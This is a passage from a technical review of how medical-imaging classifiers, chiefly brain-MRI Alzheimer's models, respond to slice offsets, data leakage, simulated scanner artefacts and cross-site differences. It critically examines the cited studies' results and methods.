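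The same column also gives a rough idea of how noisy the accuracies are. Segments 5 and 11 are mirror images, and Alzheimer's disease usually affects both sides of the brain, yet their accuracies differ by 6.2 points. Segments 4 and 12, another mirrored pair, differ by 3.5 points. Mohsin and Abdulameer attribute the top result, in axial segment 9, to the hippocampus and the tissue around it. They may be right, but segment 9 leads the segments directly above and below it by only 3 to 4 points, less than the difference between segments 5 and 11.

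The other tasks have even stranger jumps. In telling Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment, coronal segments 7, 8 and 9 gave 92.3%, 69.4% and 90.6%. Segment 8 was the best coronal segment for telling mild cognitive impairment from health, at 89.9%, so its low result in the first task seems more likely to come from a failed training run than from anatomy. For that first task, the paper also reports an average of 84.2% for the sagittal slices, which is lower than all nine sagittal results. The correct average is 88.2%, so sagittal slices did better than coronal slices (85.2%), which the paper ranks first.

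All of these accuracies may be too high, because Mohsin and Abdulameer don't state that they kept all of a person's scans in the same set. They count scans rather than people, and many of their 1,125 scans of Alzheimer's patients must be from repeat visits, since Wen and colleagues had 336 such patients in their ADNI sample, with 1,106 scanning sessions between them. In an earlier experiment that Wen and colleagues describe, splitting repeat visits by image instead of by person raised accuracy by 8 points.

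Even with perfect data, this kind of study would not measure sensitivity to slice position. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of a network trained on slices from position i and tested on slices from position j. Training a separate network at each position gives A(i, i), which indicates how much evidence of disease each position contains. A slice-offset curve requires A(i, i + s), where the network stays the same and only the test slice moves. If j = i + s, the total loss splits into two parts:

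A(i, i) − A(i, j) = [A(i, i) − A(j, j)] + [A(j, j) − A(i, j)].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the new position is less informative. The second is the accuracy lost because the network was trained at a different position. Suppose a network is 90% accurate at its own position and 70% accurate 5 mm higher, where a network trained for that height reaches 86%. Then 4 of the 20 lost points come from missing evidence and 16 from the network's dependence on the position it was trained at. A study that trained a new network at each height would measure only the 4-point loss.

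How the slices were chosen would also affect the curve. The slice with the highest entropy can lie anywhere in its segment, and if the cropped brain is 150 mm tall, each segment is 10 mm thick. So the networks probably trained on slices whose heights varied by several millimetres, and they may tolerate an offset better than a network trained only on slice 127 of registered brains.

### Moving a whole chest scan

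*Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis from 3D CT* kept its networks fixed and shifted the input chest CT volumes by 5 to 30 slices in both directions along the body. The slices were 0.75 mm apart after resampling, so the shifts were 3.75 to 22.5 mm. The shifts did not change the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over 18 abnormalities) of the paper's own model or of the 3D networks it was compared with.

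This is good evidence that whole-volume chest models can tolerate such shifts, but several features of the experiment make the task much easier than it would be for a single-slice brain classifier.

Each volume has 240 slices. The largest shift pushes out 30 of them at one end and pads the other end with 30 slices of air, so 210 slices remain, and with them most of the evidence. In a single-slice classifier, a shift of 22.5 mm would replace the entire input.

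The labels apply to the whole volume. A language model extracted them from reports in which radiologists recorded whether an abnormality was present anywhere in the chest. A collapsed area of lung can move 20 mm and still be in the input, and its label will still be correct. A brain scan's diagnosis applies to the whole person, but the classifier receives only one slice, which may not show the evidence for that diagnosis.

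Pooling then removes most of the remaining dependence on position. The paper's model groups the slices into 80 sets of three, turns each set into a vector, lets nearby vectors influence one another and averages the results. Replacing 30 slices with air directly changes only 10 of the 80 vectors. The links between vectors depend on the distance between them, which a shift doesn't alter. The model also uses a learned code for each set's place in the body, but adding this code raised macro-F1 by only 0.2 points, so the model probably relies on it very little.

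Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the 3D networks were equally stable. They also received the whole volume, and they trained on scans that the software had cropped or padded to size without registering. So the training scans probably already varied in position, unlike registered brains.

Macro-F1, like accuracy, can hide changes in predictions that cancel out. The paper's own model scored about 57% before any shift, so many such changes could go unnoticed.

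### Using more than one slice

A single slice can carry useful information. Wen and colleagues found only one study, among the slice-based studies they reviewed, with neither leakage nor a misleading score. It used one axial slice from the middle of each volume and distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 81% accuracy.

Kim and colleagues improved their best accuracy slightly by combining two neighbouring coronal slices, from 88.3% to 91.0% on ADNI and from 82.8% to 86.1% on their own hospital's scans. But they trained a separate branch of the network on each slice before joining the branches. If the head moves by 4.5 mm, the distance between the slices, one branch receives the anatomy that the other was trained on, so half of the expected anatomy is still in the input but goes to the wrong branch.

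Applying the same network to every slice and combining the outputs by vote avoids this, except for any weights tied to slice numbers. Wen and colleagues compared such a vote with three 3D designs on 100 Alzheimer's patients and 100 healthy people held out of training. The table gives balanced accuracy after training on first visits only or on all visits.

| Design | First visits | All visits |
|---|---|---|
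| 129 sagittal slices, one network, weighted vote | 76% | 74% |
| 36 blocks covering the brain, one 3D network each, weighted vote | 81% | 86% |
| Whole volume, one 3D network | 82% | 85% |
| Cubes around the two hippocampi, one 3D network, weighted vote | 89% | 85% |

The slice vote came last both times. However, a linear classifier using grey matter maps reached 88% and 87%, so a deep 3D network isn't essential for this task.

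The slice vote's poor result may be due mainly to the training labels rather than the missing third dimension. Every slice from an Alzheimer's patient had the label "Alzheimer's", so the network had to learn from many slices that had this label but showed no visible atrophy.

Gupta, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Models Trained on Natural Images to 3D MRI*, avoided this by combining the slices before making a prediction. A 2D network turns each slice xₖ into a vector r(xₖ), and a final layer g makes one prediction from the average of all K vectors:

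output = g((1/K) Σₖ r(xₖ)).

The label then applies only to the person, and training can adjust r to pick out the slices that matter. With a 2D network pretrained on photographs, this design reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on ADNI scans from people not in the training set, compared with 88.4% for a 3D network.

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the head moves up by exactly one slice, and only empty slices enter and leave the volume, the average stays the same. The design is therefore invariant to whole-slice shifts through the plane, for the same reason that global average pooling is invariant to whole-voxel shifts within it. Tilts, sideways shifts and shifts by a fraction of a slice still change the vectors.

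This invariance has a cost, because the order of the slices may contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues tried to restore it by adding a learned position code pₖ to each slice's vector, so that the network uses r(xₖ) + pₖ. They warn that this may make a model more sensitive to small changes in alignment. With a plain average, however, the formula gives

(1/K) Σₖ (r(xₖ) + pₖ) = (1/K) Σₖ r(xₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ pₖ.

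The last term is the same for every scan, so the code gives no information about which slice was where. It could do so only if a nonlinear step came between adding the codes and taking the average, as in the chest CT model, or if the codes affected each slice's weight.

Consistent with this, balanced accuracy with the pretrained network and axial slices was 88.6% with or without the code. Among the other versions, the code raised accuracy in some and lowered it in others, usually by less than the variation between training runs.

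Gupta and colleagues also used the design to estimate people's age from brain scans in the large UK Biobank collection. They gave it all the sagittal slices of each brain, so the results don't show how well it would do with only one slice or how much that slice's position would matter.

| Model | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| 3D network | 2.79 |
| Slices averaged, small 2D network | 2.83 |
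| The same, with position codes | 2.85 |
| Slices weighted by attention, small 2D network | 2.84 |
| The same, with position codes | 2.89 |
| Slices averaged, pretrained 2D network | 2.72 |
| The same, with position codes | 2.72 |

In the attention version, the network weights each slice separately, so the position codes can have a real effect. The codes increased the error slightly, but by less than the variation between runs. At least for these two tasks, there seems to be little reason to give up through-plane invariance to add position codes.

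### How leakage hides the problem

Splitting slices at random instead of by patient causes severe data leakage. Suppose each patient supplies eight slices and 80% of all slices go into training. For each test slice, an average of 5.6 of the patient's other seven slices are in the training set. The chance that none of them are is about one in 78,000.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured the effect in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021) by training the same networks with both kinds of split. They registered the scans and took the eight axial slices with the highest entropy from each person. Two of the datasets contained scans of Alzheimer's patients, the other two contained scans of people newly diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, and all four included healthy people for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of one of the three networks they tested.

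| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.1% | 97.0% | 30.9 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.5% | 95.2% | 28.8 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 46.9% | 94.4% | 47.4 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43.0% | 97.8% | 54.8 |

Splitting the data by slice therefore inflated accuracy by about 29 to 55 percentage points. The inflation was largest for Parkinson's disease, where accuracy was no better than guessing when the data were split by person. When Yagis and colleagues cut the OASIS sample to 34 people, this network's accuracy fell to 54.3% with the split by person but rose to 99.3% with the split by slice.

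The 200 people in the OASIS sample were also given random labels, which removed any link between the scans and the diagnosis. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when the data were split by person, but about 96% when they were split by slice. The networks could only have reached 96% by memorising each person's brain and its label.

Better-trained networks might have narrowed the gap. When the data were split by person, many of the networks were close to 100% accurate on their training data but far less accurate on the test data. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting could have raised the test accuracy with this split.

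Memorisation would also spoil a test of slice offset. Suppose the test moves from slice 100 of a patient's scan to slice 102, and slices 99, 101 and 103 were in the training set. A network that has memorised this patient will give the same label at every offset, so its consistency will be close to 100%. For a new patient, the network has no memorised label, so the same offset might change its diagnosis. The problem can arise even if the test slices were never used in training, because slices a millimetre or two apart look almost the same.

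Leakage also makes comparisons between slice orientations hard to interpret. Ramalho, Bortolato and colleagues, in *The impact of the orientation of MRI slices*, report accuracies of 97% to 99% in telling people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people, and recommend coronal slices. They shuffled the images before splitting them, which distributed each patient's images randomly among the sets. This causes leakage, although they state that it minimised it. Their 250 healthy participants supplied 34,640 coronal images, or about 139 each, and many of those images must show parts of the head with little information about memory loss. Near-perfect accuracy across all of them suggests that the network was recognising individual people, so the small differences between orientations are weak evidence of where the signs of disease are.

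A network trained with leakage isn't necessarily worse than one trained properly. When Wen and colleagues deliberately split their data by slice, balanced accuracy on the validation set rose from 79% to 100%. On the 200 people they had held out, that network scored 75%, and the network trained with a proper split scored 76%.

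## Simulated noise, motion and contrast changes

Noise, movement during the scan and different scanner settings change an image's voxel values, whereas shifting a finished image by whole voxels only moves them. Most of these changes in value arise before the image is formed, so researchers simulate them in the data from which the scanner builds the image.

### How researchers simulate a faulty scan

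An MRI scanner records k-space, a grid of numbers in which each entry gives the strength and phase of one wave pattern. Entries near the centre describe slow variation, such as the overall brightness of the brain, and entries near the edge describe fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform adds up the waves, and the magnitude of the result is the image. Each wave covers the whole field of view, so a fault in one entry affects every voxel.

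Few public datasets of diagnosed patients include the raw k-space data, so researchers usually compute the Fourier transform of the finished image, alter it and transform it back. The finished image no longer contains the original phase or the separate signals from the scanner's receiver coils. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) gives typical formulas. Below, I is an image with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and J is the altered image.

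Rician noise imitates thermal noise, which enters the real and imaginary parts of the scanner's signal separately:

J = √((I + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²).

Here σ is the noise level, and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution for each voxel. In bright tissue the noise looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. In air, where I is 0, J can't be negative and averages about 1.25σ, so the black background turns grey. The formula gives every voxel the same noise level, but on a scanner with several coils the level varies across the image.

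Ghosting appears when something periodic, such as breathing or a pulsing artery, makes the lines of k-space inconsistent with one another. The simulation multiplies every third line by a factor α below 1. If the central line is one of them, this works out as

J(x) = |(1 − a) · I(x) − a · I(x − N/3) − a · I(x + N/3)|, with a = (1 − α)/3,

where N is the width of the image. Two faint copies of the head appear, each a third of the field of view away. This leaves out what happens when a patient turns their head halfway through. A fuller simulation puts the head in several positions, computes k-space for each, and assembles one k-space from parts of all of them.

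Gibbs ringing comes from the limited number of frequencies that a scanner records. The simulation keeps only the central c entries along an axis of k-space and sets the rest to zero:

K′[k] = K[k] if |k − k₀| ≤ (c − 1)/2, and 0 otherwise,

where k₀ is the centre. Ripples appear beside sharp edges, and fine detail disappears with them. Real scanners often soften the cut-off with a filter, which this formula omits.

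A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness caused by uneven radio waves or coil sensitivity. The simulation multiplies the image by

B = 1 − λ[(x − x₀)²/H² + (y − y₀)²/W² + (z − z₀)²/D²],

where H, W and D are the dimensions of the volume and (x₀, y₀, z₀) is its centre. The image is therefore always brightest in the middle. In a real scan the bright region can lie to one side, and tissue close to a coil is often brighter than the centre of the head.

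Gamma contrast simulates different scanner settings with the transformation J = I^γ. Mid-greys become brighter when γ is below 1 and darker when it is above 1. This transformation cannot change which of two tissues is brighter, but real scanner settings can. For example, fluid is darker than white matter in a T1-weighted scan and brighter in a T2-weighted one.

Mielcarz and colleagues also simulate k-space spikes, which are two extra-strong entries that cover the image in stripes, and Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring voxels.

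### Five pretrained encoders

Mielcarz and colleagues applied these seven artefacts, at five settings each, to scans of 95 people with brain tumours from six centres in Nigeria. Each person had four types of MRI scan, so this produced 13,300 altered volumes. The researchers passed these and the originals through five pretrained 3D encoders, which are networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers, called a representation, that others can use to build a classifier.

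They compared the representations in two ways. Let X and Y be tables with one row per patient, before and after the artefact, each with its average row subtracted. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the patients have kept their arrangement relative to one another, apart from rotation and overall scale. The second measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the patients spread over. It equals exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ), where pⱼ is the jth direction's share of the spread. Twenty equal directions give 20, and a single dominant one gives about 1.

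| Encoder | Pretraining data | Most stable under | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 100,000 volumes of many organs | Noise, blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Spikes and strong bias fields, though only gradually |
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes | Blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Noise, bias fields, spikes |
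| BrainFM | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Mild settings | Noise, blur, bias fields, ghosting, Gibbs ringing |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | None consistently | Most artefacts, especially those made in k-space |

3DINO was the most stable overall. For BrainIAC, CKA approached zero under the k-space artefacts. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the models' ranking, since NeuroVFM had about fifty times as much as 3DINO. In many cases CKA fell while effective rank hardly changed, so checking effective rank alone would have missed the effect. In these cases, the artefacts changed how the patients' embeddings were arranged relative to one another without collapsing them into fewer dimensions.

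Preprocessing may account for part of BrainIAC's poor result. Scans in this collection are skull-stripped, with every voxel outside the brain set to exactly zero, and BrainIAC's software computes the mean and spread of the intensities from the non-zero voxels only. Simulating an artefact in k-space, even a mild one, leaves small positive values almost everywhere in the background. The mean and spread then come mostly from the background, which fills about five-sixths of the volume, so the network receives very different values for the brain. Bias fields and gamma changes leave the background at zero. Resetting the background to zero after each artefact would test this explanation.

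CKA also misses any artefact that moves every patient's representation by the same amount, because it subtracts the average first. CKA would stay at 1, but a classifier trained on clean scans could then classify every patient as healthy. This kind of shift is probably small for 3DINO, since its clean and altered scans overlapped in a two-dimensional map of the representations. With BrainFM and NeuroVFM, the clean and altered scans formed separate groups for some artefacts.

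Mielcarz and colleagues tested whether the same artefacts disturb a practical task by running TumorSynth, an unrelated program that outlines tumours and brain tissue. They compared its outlines on clean and altered scans using the Dice score, which measures overlap and is 1 for identical outlines. Ghosting changed the outlines most, with Dice falling from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, but it barely affected 3DINO, NeuroVFM or Neuro-SimCLR. Spikes disturbed most of the encoders but changed the outlines only moderately. One network's response to an artefact is therefore a poor predictor of how another network will respond to it.

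### What the severity levels mean

Mielcarz and colleagues chose their five levels by eye, aiming for a range from subtle to pronounced while keeping the anatomy recognisable. The scans belong to the BraTS tumour project, whose standard volume is 240 × 240 × 155 voxels of 1 mm. The last column of the table shows the effect of the strongest level on a volume of that size.

| Artefact | Mildest | Strongest | Effect of the strongest level |
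|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise, σ | 0.07 | 0.15 | Air rises from 0 to an average of 0.19 |
| Ghosting, α | 0.70 | 0.45 | Two copies at 18% of the head's brightness |
| Gibbs ringing, c | 169 | 107 | Resolution along a 240 mm axis falls from 1 mm to 2.2 mm |
| Bias field, λ | 0.6 | 1.4 | Brightness at the edge of the brain falls by up to about 25% |
| Gamma, γ | 0.8 | 0.4 or 2.0 | A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.76 or 0.25 |
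| Spikes, relative to the k-space maximum | 0.45 | 1.05 | Each spike adds a wave as strong as 1.05 times the volume's mean brightness |
| Gaussian blur, voxels | 0.6 | 1.4 | Each voxel's value spreads over about 3 mm |

The nominal level of the bias field can be misleading, because even the strongest level changes the brain only moderately. At the corners of the volume, each of the three terms in the formula equals ¼, so the gain is 1 − 0.75λ, which is 0.55 for λ = 0.6 and −0.05 for λ = 1.4. A negative gain is physically impossible, and the software clips the result to zero, but the corners contain only air. Within a typical brain, the gain is lowest at the top and bottom, where it is roughly 0.89 at the mildest level and 0.75 at the strongest.

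Levels chosen by eye are not comparable between artefacts. If an encoder is robust to level 3 blur but not level 3 noise, it may be more sensitive to noise, or level 3 noise may just be a bigger change. The gamma levels aren't in order of strength, because they run from 0.4 to 2.0 and the mildest is in the middle.

One alternative is for all researchers to test on the same altered images. MedMNIST-C provides ready-made test sets with noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions for MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses MedMNIST-C to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains a network to keep its predictions stable under the tiny pixel changes that disrupt them most. The table gives balanced accuracy.

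| Images | Training | Unaltered | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, nine classes | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Bowel tissue, nine classes | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, four classes | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, four classes | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

After ordinary training, accuracy on the corrupted retinal scans was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another of their experiments may explain this. They altered each training image imperceptibly so that a trained network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a pathologist, the new training set would look mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 59% of unaltered bowel images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Patterns too faint for people to see therefore carry information about the class, and noise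 or blur probably destroys these patterns first. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the networks were not trained on corrupted images. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

Shared test sets make models comparable, but their designers still have to choose how strong the corruptions are. Zhang and colleagues used the same bowel images to measure probabilistic robustness against the true labels. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its robustness was 77% for changes in colour saturation, 66% for defocus and 40% for motion blur. For changes in brightness, it was 63% in one direction and 77% in the other. The larger ResNet-50 did better on defocus, at 72%, but about the same on motion blur, at 41%. All these figures are well above the 24.9% average on MedMNIST-C. The two studies used different networks, image sizes, corruptions and corruption strengths,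 so a hospital cannot use either study's figures to predict how often errors will occur.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, set severity by how much each corruption changes the image. They use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. Leaving out two small constants, it is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ/(μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ/(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where the μs are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² their variances, and σₓᵧ their covariance. Identical images score 1. Level 1 covers scores of 0.90 to 0.98, level 5 covers 0.50 to 0.59, and for each corruption a binary search adjusts the strength until the score falls in the right band. Some corruptions never reach level 5.

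This puts noise and blur on one scale, but it fails for translation, which is one of the 12 basic corruptions in the benchmark. SSIM compares voxels at the same coordinates, so it scores anatomy that has moved as if it had changed. If a wave pattern that repeats every 16 mm moves by d mm, the mean and variance stay the same in a window that covers whole waves, and the score is cos(2πd/16). A 2 mm shift scores 0.71, which is level 3, and a 4 mm shift scores 0, far beyond level 5, even though all the anatomy is still there. Empty background scores 1 before and after the shift, so images with wide margins need a longer shift to reach the same level. "Level 3 translation" can therefore mean different distances in different images, which is another reason to state shifts in millimetres.

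Brightness causes a similar problem. A scan dimmed uniformly to 45% of its original brightness scores about 0.56, which is level 5. Ordinary intensity scaling removes this change completely before the scan reaches the network.

Cui and colleagues tested models that outline structures or answer questions about images, so their results don't apply directly to classifiers. Outlining brain tumours in MRI was the most stable of their segmentation tasks. The overlap between predicted and true outlines, measured by a stricter score than Dice, fell by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.050 for images from inside the bowel. The drop also depended on how a model was adapted to its task. It averaged 0.025 when all the network's weights were retrained and 0.048 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

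### Effects on a diagnosis

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested diagnoses directly in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*. Their encoder, BrainDINO, learned from 6.6 million unlabelled brain slices. They kept it fixed and trained a small classifier on its output to separate healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. They did the same with three other encoders. The table gives AUC averaged over the three groups.

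| Encoder | Unaltered scans | Gamma of 2.0 | Strongest Gibbs ringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BM-MAE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| BrainMVP | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| BrainIAC | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

BrainDINO had the highest score in every column, but it also scored highest on unaltered scans. BrainIAC's score fell less under the contrast change, by 0.04 compared with 0.06, but it was already low and had little room to fall. Under the strongest bias field, BrainDINO scored 0.71, slightly more than on unaltered scans. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, since the same classifier's AUC for the easier task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.95.

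The alterations came before preprocessing, so the results describe the whole pipeline. Preprocessing that rescales intensities can reverse a uniform change in brightness but not a gamma curve, so gamma is the harder test of the encoder.

The effect also depended on the task. Gibbs ringing left BrainDINO's Alzheimer's classification intact but worsened its age estimates and sharply reduced the accuracy of its tumour outlines, which depend on fine detail. BrainDINO's pretraining included blurred images, which may have made its predictions about the whole brain less dependent on such detail. When contrast was changed with a gamma of 2.0, BrainDINO's average error in estimating age rose from 5.5 to 7.6 years, while BM-MAE's rose from 9.1 to 34.6 years.

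Wu and colleagues suggest that pretraining suppresses differences due to acquisition. The suppression is at most partial, because in their own results a small classifier could tell from BrainDINO's output which of four types of MRI scan BrainDINO had received, with an AUC of almost 1. A classifier trained on a hospital's data could learn to use the remaining information about acquisition.

### Normalisation layers

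Part of the sensitivity to noise comes from a common component of convolutional networks. A normalisation layer rescales the values inside the network to a standard range:

â = (a − μ)/σ.

In batch normalisation, the most common kind, μ and σ are averages stored during training. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a spread of 2 in the training scans, and noise changes these to 16 and 4. The layer still subtracts 10 and divides by 2, so its output has a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, instead of the 0 and 1 that the next layer was trained on. Layer normalisation and group normalisation compute μ and σ from the scan itself, over all features or over groups of them, so they adapt to the change.

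*On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts* (Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues, 2023) compared batch, layer and group normalisation in an 18-layer network trained on clean knee MRI to detect ligament, meniscus and cartilage damage. Layer and group normalisation raised AUC over batch normalisation by 10 to 15 points under strong spikes and Rician noise, by 8 points under a bias field and by 4 points under ghosting. Performance fell more when an artefact moved the features further from batch normalisation's stored averages.

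Batch normalisation did about as well as the others under rigid motion of up to 10 mm. This fits the explanation, because moving a pattern changes its mean and spread much less than adding noise does. Replacing the normalisation layers is therefore unlikely to help when the head has moved.

Recomputing the stored averages on the altered scans helped with spikes and noise but not much with the other artefacts. It also requires a collection of scans from the new setting, whereas layer and group normalisation need only the patient's own scan.

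The knee results match those for Neuro-SimCLR in the encoder table, which was sensitive to noise, bias fields and spikes but stable under ghosting. Neuro-SimCLR is a ResNet-18, a design that normally uses batch normalisation. Batch normalisation can't be the main cause everywhere, because BrainIAC, the most sensitive of the five encoders, is a transformer, and transformers normally use layer normalisation.

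### When removing the noise makes things worse

If noise harms a classifier, removing the noise first seems an obvious remedy. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra–Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, tried this on CT slices from stroke patients, where the task was to find the slices with stroke damage. They simulated noise with

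J = Poisson(λI)/λ,

which replaces each pixel with a random count whose average is λI, divided by λ. A smaller λ gives a noisier image. They ran an existing classifier on the noisy slices, with and without an existing denoising network in front of it. The middle columns give average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks damaged slices above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.30. The last column gives the SSIM between the denoised slice and the original.

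| λ | Noisy slices | Denoised slices | SSIM after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noisiest) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | – |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | – |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 | – |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Denoising helped only at the noisiest setting. The classifier did worse on denoised slices as they became more similar to the originals, and it did worst at λ = 40, where they were almost identical.

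The most likely reason is that the classifier was trained on noisy images, so clean scans would be unlike its training data. Its training records are lost, but a test on 52 patients from another dataset supports this explanation. The classifier did no better than chance on the original scans (0.32) and much better after Ghosal and colleagues added noise (0.49 to 0.58).

They also trained new networks on all five noise levels. A classifier without denoising averaged 0.861, and one trained jointly with a denoiser averaged 0.840. The difference of −0.021 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.063 to 0.019, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from joint training. The test set had only 10 patients, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

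The new classifier without denoising was almost unaffected by the noise level, scoring 0.861 at λ = 1 and 0.858 at λ = 40. This may be a sign that it does not rely on the stroke damage itself. The software divided each slice by its brightest pixel, which is usually bone. On that scale brain tissue has a value of about 0.02, and stroke damage darkens it by perhaps 0.003. The noise in each brain pixel is more than forty times that difference at λ = 1 and about seven times at λ = 40, so a network that relied on the damage should do noticeably better at λ = 40. The classifier may instead recognise the height of the slice from the shape of the skull, since some levels of the head are more likely to contain damage. Testing it on slices at matched heights would show whether it does.

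### Cause, dose and frequency

A simulated artefact is the only difference between two versions of the same scan, so if the prediction changes, the artefact caused the change. Varying the artefact's strength gives a dose–response curve. These are advantages over comparing two hospitals, but they depend on the simulation changing only what it is supposed to change. If BrainIAC responded to a background that was no longer exactly zero, the curve for Gibbs ringing partly measures that response. The noise curve also depends on how noisy the scans were to begin with. The Nigerian scans were already noisier than the usual BraTS scans, so even the mildest simulated noise was added to existing noise.

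To predict accuracy in a clinic, one also needs to know how common each fault is:

expected accuracy = Σ (share of scans with fault f) × (accuracy under fault f).

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of clean scans, 80% of noisy ones and 60% of those with ghosting. In a clinic where 10% of scans are noisy and 2% have ghosting, it is right 88.4% of the time. If 15% have ghosting instead, perhaps because the patients find it harder to lie still, it is right 84.5% of the time. Simulation can be used to estimate the accuracy for each type of scan, but the share of each type has to be measured from the clinic's own scans.

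Artefacts also occur together, and testing them one at a time can't show how they interact. Seven artefacts at five levels give 35 single conditions but 525 pairs. Madaan and colleagues tested one pair, noise with ghosting. The order in which artefacts are simulated also matters. Blurring a noisy volume with a Gaussian one voxel wide removes about 85% of the noise, but adding the same noise after blurring leaves all of it. When a patient moves during a scan, the blur and the noise arise together in k-space, so the noise stays in the image.

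## Tests on scans from other scanners and hospitals

Simulating one artefact at a time can't reproduce every difference between two scanners, so researchers also test classifiers on real scans from other machines and hospitals. Those scans usually come from different people too, so the change of scanner may not be the only cause of a lower score.

### What each design can identify

An external test gives a rough idea of how well a classifier will perform at a hospital with similar patients and equipment, but it can't show which of these causes led to a drop in performance.

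In leave-one-site-out testing, researchers train on data from all sites but one, test on the remaining site, and repeat this until they have tested on every site. The results show how much performance varies between sites, but each result still mixes the effects of scanner and patients. Sites in one study also tend to follow a common protocol, so they may vary less than unrelated hospitals do. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) instead divides ADNI by scanner manufacturer, with 1,042 people in the Siemens group and 260 in the GE group. ADNI recruited both groups, but they contain different people, so patient differences may still affect the results.

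A travelling-heads study scans the same people on several scanners. If the visits are close together, anatomy and diagnosis stay the same, so a consistent change in the output must come from the scanning. One example is ON-Harmony, which *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026) describes. Its 20 volunteers each visited at least six of eight scanners from three manufacturers, and nine of them had five extra scans on one machine. The extra scans make it possible to split the output for person i on scanner s at repeat r into parts:

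output = average + personᵢ + scannerₛ + combinationᵢₛ + repeatᵢₛᵣ

The scanner term is the same for everyone, while the combination term covers cases where a scanner raises the output for some people and lowers it for others. This can change diagnoses even if the average stays the same. Distinguishing the combination term from ordinary variation between two scans requires repeat scans on the same machine. The main weakness of the design is that the volunteers are few and usually healthy, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in patients.

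### A drop without a scanner effect

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of patients with moderate Alzheimer's disease and 70% of those with mild disease, and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. At hospital A, where its developers trained it, 80% of the patients have moderate disease. Hospital B uses the same scanner and settings but sees people earlier in the disease, and only 20% of its patients have moderate disease.

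Sensitivity at A = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Sensitivity at B = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

Balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, although the classifier performs as well on each kind of patient as before. Comparing the hospitals within each severity group would show this, because the results are 95% for one group and 70% for the other at both hospitals.

A difference in patient mix can also hide the effect of a poorer scanner. At hospital C, a poorer scanner reduces the detection rates to 90% and 60%, but every patient has moderate disease, so sensitivity is 90%. This is the same as at A, so the external test shows no drop. With A's mix of patients, sensitivity would have been 84%.

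Disease stage greatly affects how well classifiers perform on real data. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of classifier to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in the ADNI study. Both did worse at separating people whose mild cognitive impairment later became Alzheimer's from people whose impairment stayed stable, even though these people were also in ADNI.

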